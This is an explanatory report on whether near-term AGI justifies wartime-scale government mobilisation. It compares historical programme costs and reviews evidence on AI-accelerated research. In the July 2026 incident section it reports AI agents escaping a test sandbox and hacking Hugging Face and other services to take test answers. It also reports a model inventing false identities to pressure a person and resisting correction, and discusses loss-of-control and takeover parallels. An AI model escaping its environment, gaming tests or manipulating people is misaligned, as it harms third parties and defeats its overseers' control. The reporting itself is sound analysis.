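# Does near-term AGI call for wartime-scale government action? The case, the critics and what preparedness requires

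## What AGI is and why governments are being pressed to act

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. Several large companies say they intend to build it. Some of their leaders, along with some researchers and politicians, argue that AGI may be so near, and matter so much, that governments should respond on the scale of a wartime mobilisation. Others think the danger is exaggerated, or take it seriously but think war is the wrong model for the response.

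Researchers have pursued AGI since the field of AI began, and forecasts of its arrival have a poor record. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrongly predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In the early 1980s Japan began a ten-year national computing project whose goals included a machine that could hold a casual conversation. Companies and governments then invested heavily in AI, but by the end of the decade confidence in the field had collapsed. A government that had prepared for Simon's forecast would have wasted its effort. Anyone who now calls AGI near has to explain why this time is different, and that explanation rests largely on what AI systems did in 2026.

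### The main terms

An AGI system could do a tax accountant's job one month and a structural engineer's the next, without anyone rebuilding it. The definition leaves room for argument because "matches people" can mean matching the average worker or the best one. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, proposed a scale to address this. The scale calls a system "competent" AGI if it outperforms half of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks, and "superhuman" if it outperforms all of them. Nobody has settled which level should count as AGI, so people can still disagree about whether it has arrived even when they agree on what a system can do.

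Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best human experts in nearly every field. A chess program that no grandmaster can beat does not qualify, because it only plays chess. A system that made better discoveries than the best chemists, and also wrote better software and planned better military campaigns than anyone alive, would come much closer. In the United States the word now also has an official meaning. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI" (printed in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*). Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) pointed out that this invites confusion with the scientific term. A federal document about "Super Intelligence"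 may be about ordinary AI, such as a chatbot.

An AI model is the trained program at the core of an AI product, and the companies that train the most capable models are called frontier developers. They include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; and Google.

Automated AI research means AI systems designing and testing better AI systems with little human input. A model might propose a change to how its successor learns, run the experiment and use the result to choose the next one, while people check only occasionally. This matters to governments because better systems could do better research, which would produce still better systems and shorten the time left for a public response.

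Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. One example would be a group of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves using ordinary software) that copied themselves onto computers their developer could not find and kept working after the developer tried to stop them. This would count as loss of control even if the agents were not conscious and did not wish anyone harm.

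### What AI systems could do by late 2026

The clearest example comes from mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the pattern in which prime numbers occur, that he had developed with an internal version of Claude. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the communities behind Lean, a programming language for checking proofs step by step, certified the proof the next day. Alpöge chose the line of attack, and Claude then made technical advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics. The formal proof was about 17 million lines long, and the Oxford mathematician James Maynard said that no human yet fully understood it. Within days Anthropic had used Claude to cut the formal proof to 76,000 lines, according to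 the newsletter writer Zvi in *AI #196*.

Anthropic disclosed on 4 June that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that the company also warned that AI might be approaching the ability to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight. The coding figure does not establish this, because writing code is only one part of AI research and a person may still decide what the code is for. But coding is a large part of the research, and a company that has handed it over to AI has gone some way towards automating AI research.

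Cybersecurity alarmed officials first. On 7 April Anthropic revealed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Federal Reserve chairman, Jerome Powell, held an urgent meeting with the heads of banks the same day, according to Small Wars Journal's *The Gathering AI Storm and Challenge to Stability* (2026). By early September, according to the same essay, companies were using Chinese models with similar abilities. These models were "open-weight", meaning that anyone can download, alter and run them on their own machines, so developers cannot withdraw them after release.

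Success in all three fields can be tested quickly, by putting a proof through a checker, running the code, or seeing whether an intruder gets in. It is less clear how far such success carries over to work where nobody can tell for years whether a decision was right, which includes much of what governments and companies do.

The leading developers also have stronger models they have not released. Alpöge worked with an internal version of Claude, and Mythos was unreleased when it prompted the meeting of bankers. A government that judges AI's capabilities by the products on sale will underestimate them, and only the companies know by how much.

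### The July 2026 incident

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI said its own models were responsible.

According to an account that OpenAI (2026) published on 21 July and updated over the following week, the company was testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that it never meant to release. Staff ran the test in an isolated environment and reduced the safeguards that make models refuse such work, so that they could measure the models' full ability. The models left that environment, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face to take the answers to the test. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* notes that no one had instructed them to do this.

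Accounts of the scope differ a little. OpenAI says its agents entered four accounts on four outside services along the way. Axios named Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, as a second victim. Modal says the agents got into a customer's exposed environment, not its own platform, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s powerful AI agents ran amok and hacked multiple services*. It is also unclear who noticed first. OpenAI says its security team discovered the activity internally, but Hugging Face had already begun to contain the intrusion when the two companies' teams made contact. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, writes that the models were loose for several days before OpenAI realised.

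OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented". It shut down and encrypted the prototype, accepted slower research in return for tighter controls, and asked two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess how the models had behaved. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told an interviewer that this was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced the company to pause training.

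Other developers then found cases of their own, which AP's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) lists. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found that its models had broken into three organisations. Meta disclosed one such case in August, which it blamed on a misconfiguration that had left its model connected to the internet. Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May. The startup Irregular had been running the tests at both Meta and Google.

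That detail supports the sceptics, who blame human carelessness rather than the rebellion that headlines suggested. "It's not gone rogue," Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, says in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). He thinks the agent did what its testers had asked and cheated along the way. Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher, complained in Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that talk of a rogue model shifts blame from the company to its product. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency who now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, finds the same facts far more worrying. In lectures reproduced in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he argues that the intrusion followed almost the same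 course as an attempted AI takeover would, with two main differences: the agents did not treat people as obstacles to overcome, and they had no ambition to take over.

These readings conflict less than they seem to. Woodward is talking about motive, and loss of control does not depend on motive. While OpenAI did not know that the agents had got out of the test environment, nobody there could direct or correct them. But people did find and stop the intrusion, the known damage was limited, and OpenAI itself had lowered the safeguards. The incident is good evidence that agents can get out of a test environment their developer thought secure, but poor evidence that they would resist being stopped.

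A case Anthropic disclosed in October bears more directly on resistance. During a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, the model Mythos 5 invented false identities to pressure a real person into approving malicious software. Anthropic found it "very difficult" to steer the model away from its attack, even after telling it that it was on the wrong path and was dealing with real people. The company says its newer models are less prone to this.

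### The pressure on governments, July to December 2026

When the incident became public, the main American safeguard was voluntary. On 2 June Trump had signed an order that invited frontier developers to submit new models for a government review of up to 30 days before release. Pressure for something stronger came from several sides over the next five months.

- 21 July: OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.
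- 23 July: Two members of Congress introduced a bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical means to slow them or shut them down.
- 29 July: Public Citizen (2026) and other advocacy groups asked Congress for legally enforceable safety standards.
- August: Members of Congress demanded that OpenAI release its logs and answer questions by 24 August, in a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar (2026).
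- By early September: More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition for an international framework to slow AI development.
- 10 September: Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI and called its handling of the test "reckless", according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026).
- 12 September: Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a global slowdown.
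- 24 September: Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that an OpenAI agent had infiltrated a government health statistics portal in June and that the company had taken too long to reveal it.
- 26 September: OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models, as Ortutay (2026), in *A timeline of developments in AI safety*, reports, and two days later it delayed the release of a new one.
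- 29 September: Trump discussed AI risks with technology executives over lunch and signed the "Super Intelligence" order, while companies signed an accord of their own, which Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, covers.
- Mid-October: The US government's Super Intelligence Force met for the first time and commissioned a report on AI risk, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*.
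- 5 November: METR reported that AI development at Anthropic was running roughly twice as fast as in previous years, though Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence.
- November: Christiano used the lectures to argue that developers should probably slow down at once.
- 2 December: Senator Bernie Sanders called AI a national emergency on the Senate floor, although only the president can formally declare one, as Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, points out.
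- Early December: US cybersecurity agencies and eight large technology companies urged a rapid move to new forms of encryption, after advances that Zvi, in *AI #197*, describes as a big deal.

When a reporter asked President Trump on 10 September about AI leading to human extinction, he replied, "No, I don't have any" concerns, and said the worry was failing to "win AI" against China. Sanger and Volz report the exchange in *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*, along with the views of two prominent critics of the warnings. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, dismissed one Anthropic engineer's public resignation as part of a media operation to frighten people into regulation. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said the cybersecurity industry had whipped up the new fear. In a Quinnipiac University poll that Hindustan Times cites,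 however, 71% of respondents wanted stricter guardrails on AI.

The people who want governments to do more have different aims. Amodei and the petitioners want the leading companies to slow down together. Trump wants the United States to stay ahead. George Franco, the retired special forces officer who wrote the Small Wars Journal essay, appeals to Churchill's example in the Second World War but asks for civil defence: local stockpiles, trained volunteers, and power and water systems that can survive an attack. A government could mobilise for any of these aims, and pursuing one might set back another. This raises two questions: whether a wartime-scale response is warranted, and for which aim; and what a government would need in place to be prepared, whether or not it mobilises now.

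## What counts as wartime-scale mobilisation

In a mobilisation, a government redirects a large share of money, people and legal authority to one urgent aim. Those who want one for AI have very different scales in mind. Some cite the Manhattan Project, the secret programme that built the first atomic bombs, while others cite the whole American effort in the Second World War, which at its peak took a share of the economy about ninety times as large.

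Three measures help to keep such proposals apart:

- Public spending: how much the government spends on the aim in a year, as a share of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the economy produces in that year.
- Legal compulsion: how far the government orders firms and people to act, instead of paying or persuading them.
- Central direction: whether one authority chooses the aim and decides who does what to reach it.

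A response can be extreme on one measure and mild on another. A government that ordered every frontier developer to stop training new models would use a great deal of compulsion but spend almost nothing, while one that paid for all their data centres without conditions would do the opposite. An effort is fully wartime-scale only when it is high on all three measures.

### How mobilisation differs from other government action

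An emergency declaration gives a government legal powers it otherwise lacks, but the government may then do very little with them. The United States has dozens of national emergencies in force at once, though few Americans could name one. Most serve as the legal basis for foreign sanctions.

Industrial policy subsidises or protects chosen industries. In the CHIPS Act of 2022, Congress set aside about $39 billion to subsidise chip factories in the United States, and companies that disliked the conditions could turn the money down. Nationalisation transfers a firm to state ownership and can happen without mobilisation, as when Britain nationalised its coal mines in 1947, after the Second World War. During that war, the United States relied mostly on private companies for war production, although the government paid for and owned many of the new plants.

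Ordinary regulation sets conditions on what firms have chosen to do. For example, an aviation regulator can ground an unsafe airliner but cannot order its manufacturer to switch from airliners to bombers, which is roughly what the American government told the car industry to do in 1942.

### The War Production Board

President Franklin Roosevelt created the War Production Board in January 1942, a few weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor, to decide what American industry would make. Some of its orders stopped civilian production. The last civilian cars were built that February, and carmakers did not start making them again until 1945. Other orders cut the output of household appliances or limited how much cloth a manufacturer could put into a skirt.

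The Board also controlled supplies. At first it relied on priority ratings, which determined whose orders suppliers filled first. But so many military orders carried high ratings that a rating no longer guaranteed delivery. In 1943 the Board therefore began allotting steel, copper and aluminium to the armed services and other agencies, which passed the allotments down to their contractors. A factory without an allotment could not buy these metals at any price.

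Car companies switched to making tanks, aircraft and aircraft engines. At Willow Run in Michigan, Ford eventually produced about one heavy bomber an hour. The companies stayed privately owned and made profits, and many of the Board's officials came from business.

Other agencies fixed prices, rationed food and petrol, and drafted about ten million men. The government was also willing to use force against a firm that refused an order. In 1944, soldiers carried the head of the retailer Montgomery Ward out of his office after he defied a ruling in a labour dispute.

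The order that stopped car production cost the Treasury little. The large expense was buying what the factories made next. A government that wanted only to stop or slow an industry could use orders like the Board's without that expense.

### What the historical programmes cost

The Second World War cost the United States $296 billion at the time, or $4.1 trillion in 2011 prices, according to the Congressional Research Service report *Costs of Major U.S. Wars* (Daggett, 2010). In 1945, the peak year, the war took 35.8% of GDP, and all defence spending together took 37.5%. These figures are on the low side because Daggett counted only the rise in army and navy spending above its pre-war average, and left out veterans' benefits, interest on war debt and aid to allies.

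The Manhattan Project was much smaller by comparison. It was originally estimated to cost about $148 million but cost $2.2 billion between 1942 and 1946, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. Apollo cost $19.4 billion over fourteen years. Annual spending on each peaked at 0.4% of GDP.

The service dates the Manhattan Project's peak to 1946, probably by mistake. It also puts peak spending at 1% of the federal budget. If that was 0.4% of GDP, the whole budget was about 40% of GDP, which fits 1944. By 1946 the government was demobilising and its budget had fallen to about a quarter of GDP.

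Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and buy COVID-19 vaccines, has no agreed final cost. *The Funding* (2021), by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that the government had committed about $13 billion to vaccines by the end of 2020 and at least $20 billion by mid-March 2021. By January 2022 the total, including purchases, had passed $30 billion, according to a Reuters report carried by Rappler. US GDP was more than $21 trillion a year in that period, so the programme probably took less than 0.1% of GDP each year.

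### Converting the costs to today's economy

Adjusting these sums for inflation shows what the same purchases would cost now, but not what share of its output the country gave up, because the economy has also grown. Daggett gives the example of the War of 1812, which cost only about $1.6 billion in 2011 prices. In 1813, though, the war consumed more than 2% of American output, a share that would have been more than $300 billion in 2010.

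The better method for judging scale is to take each programme's share of GDP in its peak year and apply it to GDP now. In the second quarter of 2025, American GDP was running at $30,486 billion a year, according to FRED's *Gross Domestic Product* (2025), a data series that the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis publishes. The two sums are then:

- A Manhattan Project: 0.004 × $30,486 billion = $122 billion a year.
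- A war economy: 0.358 × $30,486 billion = $10,914 billion a year, or about $10.9 trillion.

| Programme | Total cost at the time | Peak year | Peak share of GDP | Same share of GDP in mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second World War | $296 billion | 1945 | 35.8% | $10.9 trillion |
| Manhattan Project | $2.2 billion | Probably 1944 | 0.4% | $122 billion |
| Apollo | $19.4 billion | 1966 | 0.4% | $122 billion |
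| Operation Warp Speed | More than $30 billion by January 2022 | 2020 or 2021 | Under 0.1% | Under $30 billion |

Late-2026 figures would be somewhat higher because the economy has grown since mid-2025. GDP in current dollars rose 4.6% in the year to mid-2025 and was growing at an annual rate of 6.2% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). If growth stayed between those rates, GDP had reached $32 trillion to $33 trillion by that quarter. A Manhattan Project would then cost about $130 billion a year and a war economy about $11.6 trillion.

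The federal government spent about $7 trillion in 2025. It could pay for a Manhattan Project by borrowing a little more. A war economy would cost $11 trillion a year, more than the whole budget. *Financing Issues and Economic Effects of American Wars* (Labonte, 2006) lists four ways to pay for a war: higher taxes, cuts to other spending, borrowing from the public and creating money. To spend that much, a government would probably need all four, and each would affect households.

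So "a Manhattan Project for AI" and "a war economy for AI" differ by more than $10 trillion a year in spending. Politicians use the first phrase loosely. For example, the Trump administration has compared its Genesis Mission, a programme to apply AI to science, to the Manhattan Project.

### How large a national AGI project could get

In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025) tried to define the phrase. They assumed that the US government would start the project, that it would pool the private sector's AI resources, and that spending on computing would reach the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or Apollo at its peak. On these assumptions, that spending would be $122 billion to $244 billion a year. The upper figure uses 0.8% of GDP, which was the whole space agency's budget at the time; Apollo alone took half that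 share.

Berg and Ho calculated that $244 billion a year for three years would buy enough chips to train a model with about 10,000 times the computation used for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. The project could train it by the end of 2027, about two years earlier than if existing trends continued. The training run would need about 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City uses on average. They thought the government could get the power by giving the project's orders priority under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president direct private industry.

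The estimate assumes that money and political support are plentiful, and Berg and Ho acknowledged that a war over Taiwan, which could prompt such a project, could also cut off its chips. They also noted that their budget was about what American companies were already on course to spend on Nvidia's AI chips. This matters for the definition of mobilisation because the government's main contribution would be to put the chips under one organisation. They thought that pooling alone would bring progress in computing scale forward by about a year.

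### Does private AI spending rival the war?

Private spending has since overtaken Berg and Ho's figures. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle made $230 billion of capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026), nearly as much as Berg and Ho's larger project would have spent in a year. Over the first nine months of 2026, the five companies' investment came to 2.3% of American GDP, almost six times the Manhattan Project's peak share. The figure is only a rough guide to AI investment in the United States, since it includes some spending abroad and leaves out every other company.

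The total may go much higher. Van Nieuwerburgh's *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026) estimates that American data centres, with their chips and power supply, will require $10.3 trillion of investment between 2025 and 2032, an average of 3.63% of GDP a year. Railways, the next most expensive new technology, took about 2.2% a year in the late nineteenth century, according to CNA's *Financing of historic AI buildout raises systemic risks in US, researcher says*. The comparison is loose because the historical figures rest on different bases and the railway figure leaves out locomotives and rolling stock, as Van Nieuwerburgh cautions in EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026). The forecast also depends on customers, since the AI industry would need revenue of about $3.7 trillion a year by 2032 for investors to earn the return they expect.

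Some commentators go further and compare the boom with the Second World War. In November 2025 the financial writer Hunt (2025) argued in *World War AI* that the United States was about to spend $4 trillion to $5 trillion on AI in four years, as much as it had spent on the war after adjusting for inflation.

This is not far off in dollars. Hunt's figure for the war, "about $4 trillion in today's dollars", matches the Congressional Research Service's figure in 2011 prices. Consumer prices rose by more than 40% between 2011 and 2025, so the war cost nearer $6 trillion in 2025 dollars. The AI figure is still about right, since Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate works out at a little over $5 trillion for an average four-year period.

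As a share of the economy, the comparison fails. Hunt acknowledges that the economy is bigger now, and puts the AI spending at about 15% of GDP, against 37% for the war at its peak. But the 15% is four years of AI spending divided by one year of GDP, while the 37% covers a single year of war. Spread over four years, $4 trillion to $5 trillion is between 3.3% and 4.1% of GDP a year. If the 15% is compared with the war's total cost instead, the war's figure is about 130%, because it cost $296 billion and American GDP in 1945 was roughly $228 billion. Either way, the war was roughly ten times the burden. By annual share of GDP, the nearest American war is Korea, which Daggett puts at 4.2% in its peak year, 1952.

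Inflation-adjusted figures mislead when comparing today's spending with the war's, because the economy is now much larger. *Just how much are we spending on AI?*, by the investor Tunguz, puts American spending in the war's peak year at $1,152 billion in 2025 dollars. The five technology companies could soon match this, as analysts expect them to invest well over $1 trillion in 2027. But that sum is less than 4% of GDP today, while the war took more than a third of GDP at the time.

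Much of the AI money also goes abroad, because companies import nearly all the chips. In the third quarter of 2026, AI-related imports subtracted about as much from American growth as AI-related investment added, according to Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026). Wartime spending went largely to American factories and workers, which is why there was less for civilians to buy.

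Hunt argues more broadly that AI will deprive the rest of the economy of capital and energy, as the war did. A year later, little sign of this had appeared in the national figures. Consumer spending rose in the third quarter of 2026, and consumer prices were rising at an annual rate of 2.1%, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis. These figures do not resemble those of a country under rationing, though national totals can hide hardship among poorer households or small firms.

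The argument is stronger for electricity. Hunt projects that data centres' share of American electricity use will rise from 4.4% in 2023 to between 22% and 25% in 2030. If that happened and governments began deciding who got electricity, civilians would face something closer to wartime controls. So far the companies have had to outbid other users for it.

### Why spending without direction is only part of mobilisation

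Private investment, however large, does not meet the first measure because the money is not public. It does show that the economy can devote a few per cent of its output to AI without being on a war footing. It falls furthest short on direction, because the companies compete, keep their methods secret from one another and build for their own customers. Their investors can also change their minds. OpenAI hoped to raise $30 billion in its latest funding round but raised $11 billion, according to Understanding AI.

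In 1943 the War Production Board could order steel moved from one use to another. A president who wanted to move a tenth of the country's AI chips to cyber defence would have to buy the computing time, persuade the companies or find a law that allowed the government to compel them. The AI boom has still created capacity that a government could redirect. The Board's orders would likewise have achieved much less without the factories Detroit already had in 1941.

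Central direction is also harder when the aim is unclear or the customers are private. In 1977 President Jimmy Carter called the effort to solve the energy crisis the "moral equivalent of war". By 2008 the federal government had spent $118 billion on energy research in 2008 dollars, more than the $98 billion it spent on Apollo, but observers have generally judged the energy research less successful. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Manhattan Project and Apollo each had one definite goal and the government as the customer, while energy research had several goals that sometimes conflicted, and its results had to sell in a private market. AI policy has both problems. Some advocates of mobilisation want to build AGI first and others want to slow it down, and private customers pay for most of the technology.

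Operation Warp Speed shows that a government can give direction with little compulsion. The health and defence departments coordinated the development, purchase and distribution of vaccines, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Operation Warp Speed Contracts for COVID-19 Vaccines and Ancillary Vaccination Materials* (2021). They backed several companies and left them to develop competing vaccines. Most of the money committed in 2020 went through agreements largely exempt from the usual purchasing rules. The government did use some legal force. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) notes that agencies took steps to make contractors put vaccine supplies first.

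The table below scores each case on the three measures. Public spending is low below 1% of GDP, medium from 1% to 10% and high above 10%. Compulsion is low if a programme only gets priority from suppliers, medium if it can also take land or override other users on a large scale, and high if orders apply to firms and people across the economy. Direction is low if the goals conflict, medium if one authority sets a goal but lets competing firms decide how to reach it, and high if that authority also manages the work.

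| Case | Public spending | Legal compulsion | Central direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second World War | High (35.8% of GDP) | High: draft, production bans, rationing | High: government allotted key materials |
| Manhattan Project | Low (0.4%) | Medium: first call on supplies, forced removal of homeowners | High: one goal under army command |
| Apollo | Low (0.4%) | Low: priority from suppliers | High: one goal under one agency |
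| Energy research after 1973 | Low (0.1%) | Low: mostly grants and contracts | Low: several conflicting goals |
| Operation Warp Speed | Low (under 0.1%) | Low: priority from suppliers | Medium: one goal, competing firms |
| Private AI investment, 2026 | Low: the 2.3% of GDP is private money | None | None |

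## The argument for mobilisation, and whether AGI is near and dangerous enough

The argument that governments should mobilise for AGI has five premises:

1. AGI may arrive within a few years.
2. It could do harm, or confer power, on the scale of a major war.
3. Preparation takes longer than the warning will last.
4. Only governments can do what is needed.
5. What is needed is of wartime scale.

The conclusion needs all five premises. If AGI were thirty years away, governments could wait and learn more. If it were near but no more dangerous than the internet, ordinary regulation would do. If preparation were quick, governments could start once the danger was plain. If companies could handle the problem themselves, governments might not need to prepare at all. The fifth premise is the easiest to overlook. Someone can believe that AI might kill billions of people and still think a licensing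 law and a few hundred inspectors would be enough.

A person who was 80% sure of each premise, with unrelated doubts about them, would be only 33% sure that all five were true. In practice the doubts are related, since AGI arriving sooner also means less warning. The first two premises claim only that AGI "may" come soon and "could" do great harm, so accepting them doesn't require certainty that either will happen. How likely these outcomes must be to justify a response depends on the burden it would impose.

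### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence on how near AGI is comes from inside Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, staff of METR studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* describes METR as a nonprofit that tests AI models and is funded by donations. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the study took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people and included about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free.

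In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces METR's summary of what it could see. The summary lists, among other things, test scores for unreleased models, the computing power used in training, headcount, spending on AI agents and internal surveys of staff. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is an index combining scores from many tests, which had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

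The result depends on the method. According to Bot Mutiny, other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR said this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or because its models are less tuned to the tests than its rivals' are.

The cause of the speed-up matters as much as its size, because only a speed-up that comes from AI could reinforce itself. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. If that guess is right, Anthropic would have been working at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help.

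Public data suggest that an improvement in method also contributed to faster AI progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds strong evidence of a speed-up since 2023 on three of four measures, but links it to the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. That kind of improvement may not happen again. METR likewise thinks that causes other than AI assistance played a large role in late 2025.

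Anthropic's staff produce far more than they used to, but its models improve only twice as fast. In the third quarter of 2026, its average engineer contributed 45 times as much code a day as in 2024, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that staff who used the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, though that figure comes from interviews and informal polls.

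Arithmetic explains some of the gap. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it instant, but the rest of the work goes no faster, the researcher gets only twice as much done. Thomas Kwa of METR has modelled Anthropic's coding gains in a personal post, though some colleagues reject his conclusions. METR found that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself, so progress still depended on how fast people worked.

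That could change soon. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing or data that would stop progress in the next twelve months. But it changed its view of the bottlenecks several times as it learned more, and it was not confident in its conclusion.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic had the right to remove anything non-public, and that it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement printed in full in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster.

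Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety and capabilities work. METR disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that it could lose access to companies later if it criticised redactions. These facts don't make the estimate wrong, but the public has to take much of it on trust.

### Anthropic's own threshold

On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet the threshold. The first is to have a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is for Anthropic to observe *or expect* that its models will improve at twice the baseline rate, provided that AI plausibly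 accounts for a substantial part of the doubling and that even greater acceleration seems likely to follow.

Anthropic said it had met the threshold, citing its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that judgment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the earlier one concerns a single model and the later one concerns the direction of the company's research.

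So the announcement is weak evidence about what AI can do today, but better evidence about what a well-informed company expects. Anthropic has not disclosed which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. A company can be sued over false statements in a prospectus, which is a reason to take the claim more seriously than a remark in an interview. But fear of lawsuits also encourages companies to disclose every risk they can think of.

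Anthropic had been slow to recognise the change. In August its public risk report put the acceleration below a factor of two. METR saw the private version and calculated 1.97 from its figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but said the company might already have crossed its threshold by then, though most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. In a November filing Anthropic admitted that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. That lends some support to the third premise, because the company with the most data noticed late.

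### Can AI choose which experiments to run?

If people still set the pace because they decide what to try, a lot depends on how quickly AI learns to make those decisions. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI designs experiments on a given problem and draws conclusions from the results, which is one part of this ability.

Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight new tasks typical of AI research, such as choosing training data or training a small language model. In each run, the model under test described experiments in words, and a separate AI system, the same in every run, coded and ran them. The model could use up to 40 hours on one powerful chip, within an overall limit of 120 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, and paid them to read up on the field beforehand. The experts used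 the same coding system and budgets, and at least two attempted each task. Jaffe and Sherburn took the best human attempt on each task as the standard.

The score is a ratio of computing time. If the best expert needs 40 hours to reach a result that a model reaches in 20, the model scores 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest of the 20 models tested, at 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). It cost about a thirtieth as much per run as the experts did. The leading models' score had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every fourteen months before that.

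Such a trend would multiply the score by 16 in a year. Jaffe and Sherburn entered it into the AI Futures Model, a forecasting model from the group behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which automated research leads quickly to superintelligence. The model's median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028, and its probability that better research judgment alone would set off a runaway acceleration rose from 51% to 88%.

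There are good reasons not to rely on that extrapolation. The fast trend covers less than a year. The quality of the models' final results, as opposed to the computing time they needed, doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no acceleration. The tasks also gave quick, clear feedback, and someone else had already chosen the problem.

Choosing research problems may be harder for AI. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI research proposals with the papers human researchers published in the same four areas, and found that the AI systems fell well short of the human communities. The systems were better at identifying the general directions people were pursuing than at turning them into the specific approaches people went on to use. The test has a weakness, since a system with better judgment than the human field might also disagree with it.

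Even people find such judgments difficult. For a test called TASTE, researchers writing on Anthropic's alignment blog collected 92 comparisons between proposals for safety research. They estimated that other human researchers would agree with the expected answer only 77% of the time.

### Forecasts of when AGI will arrive

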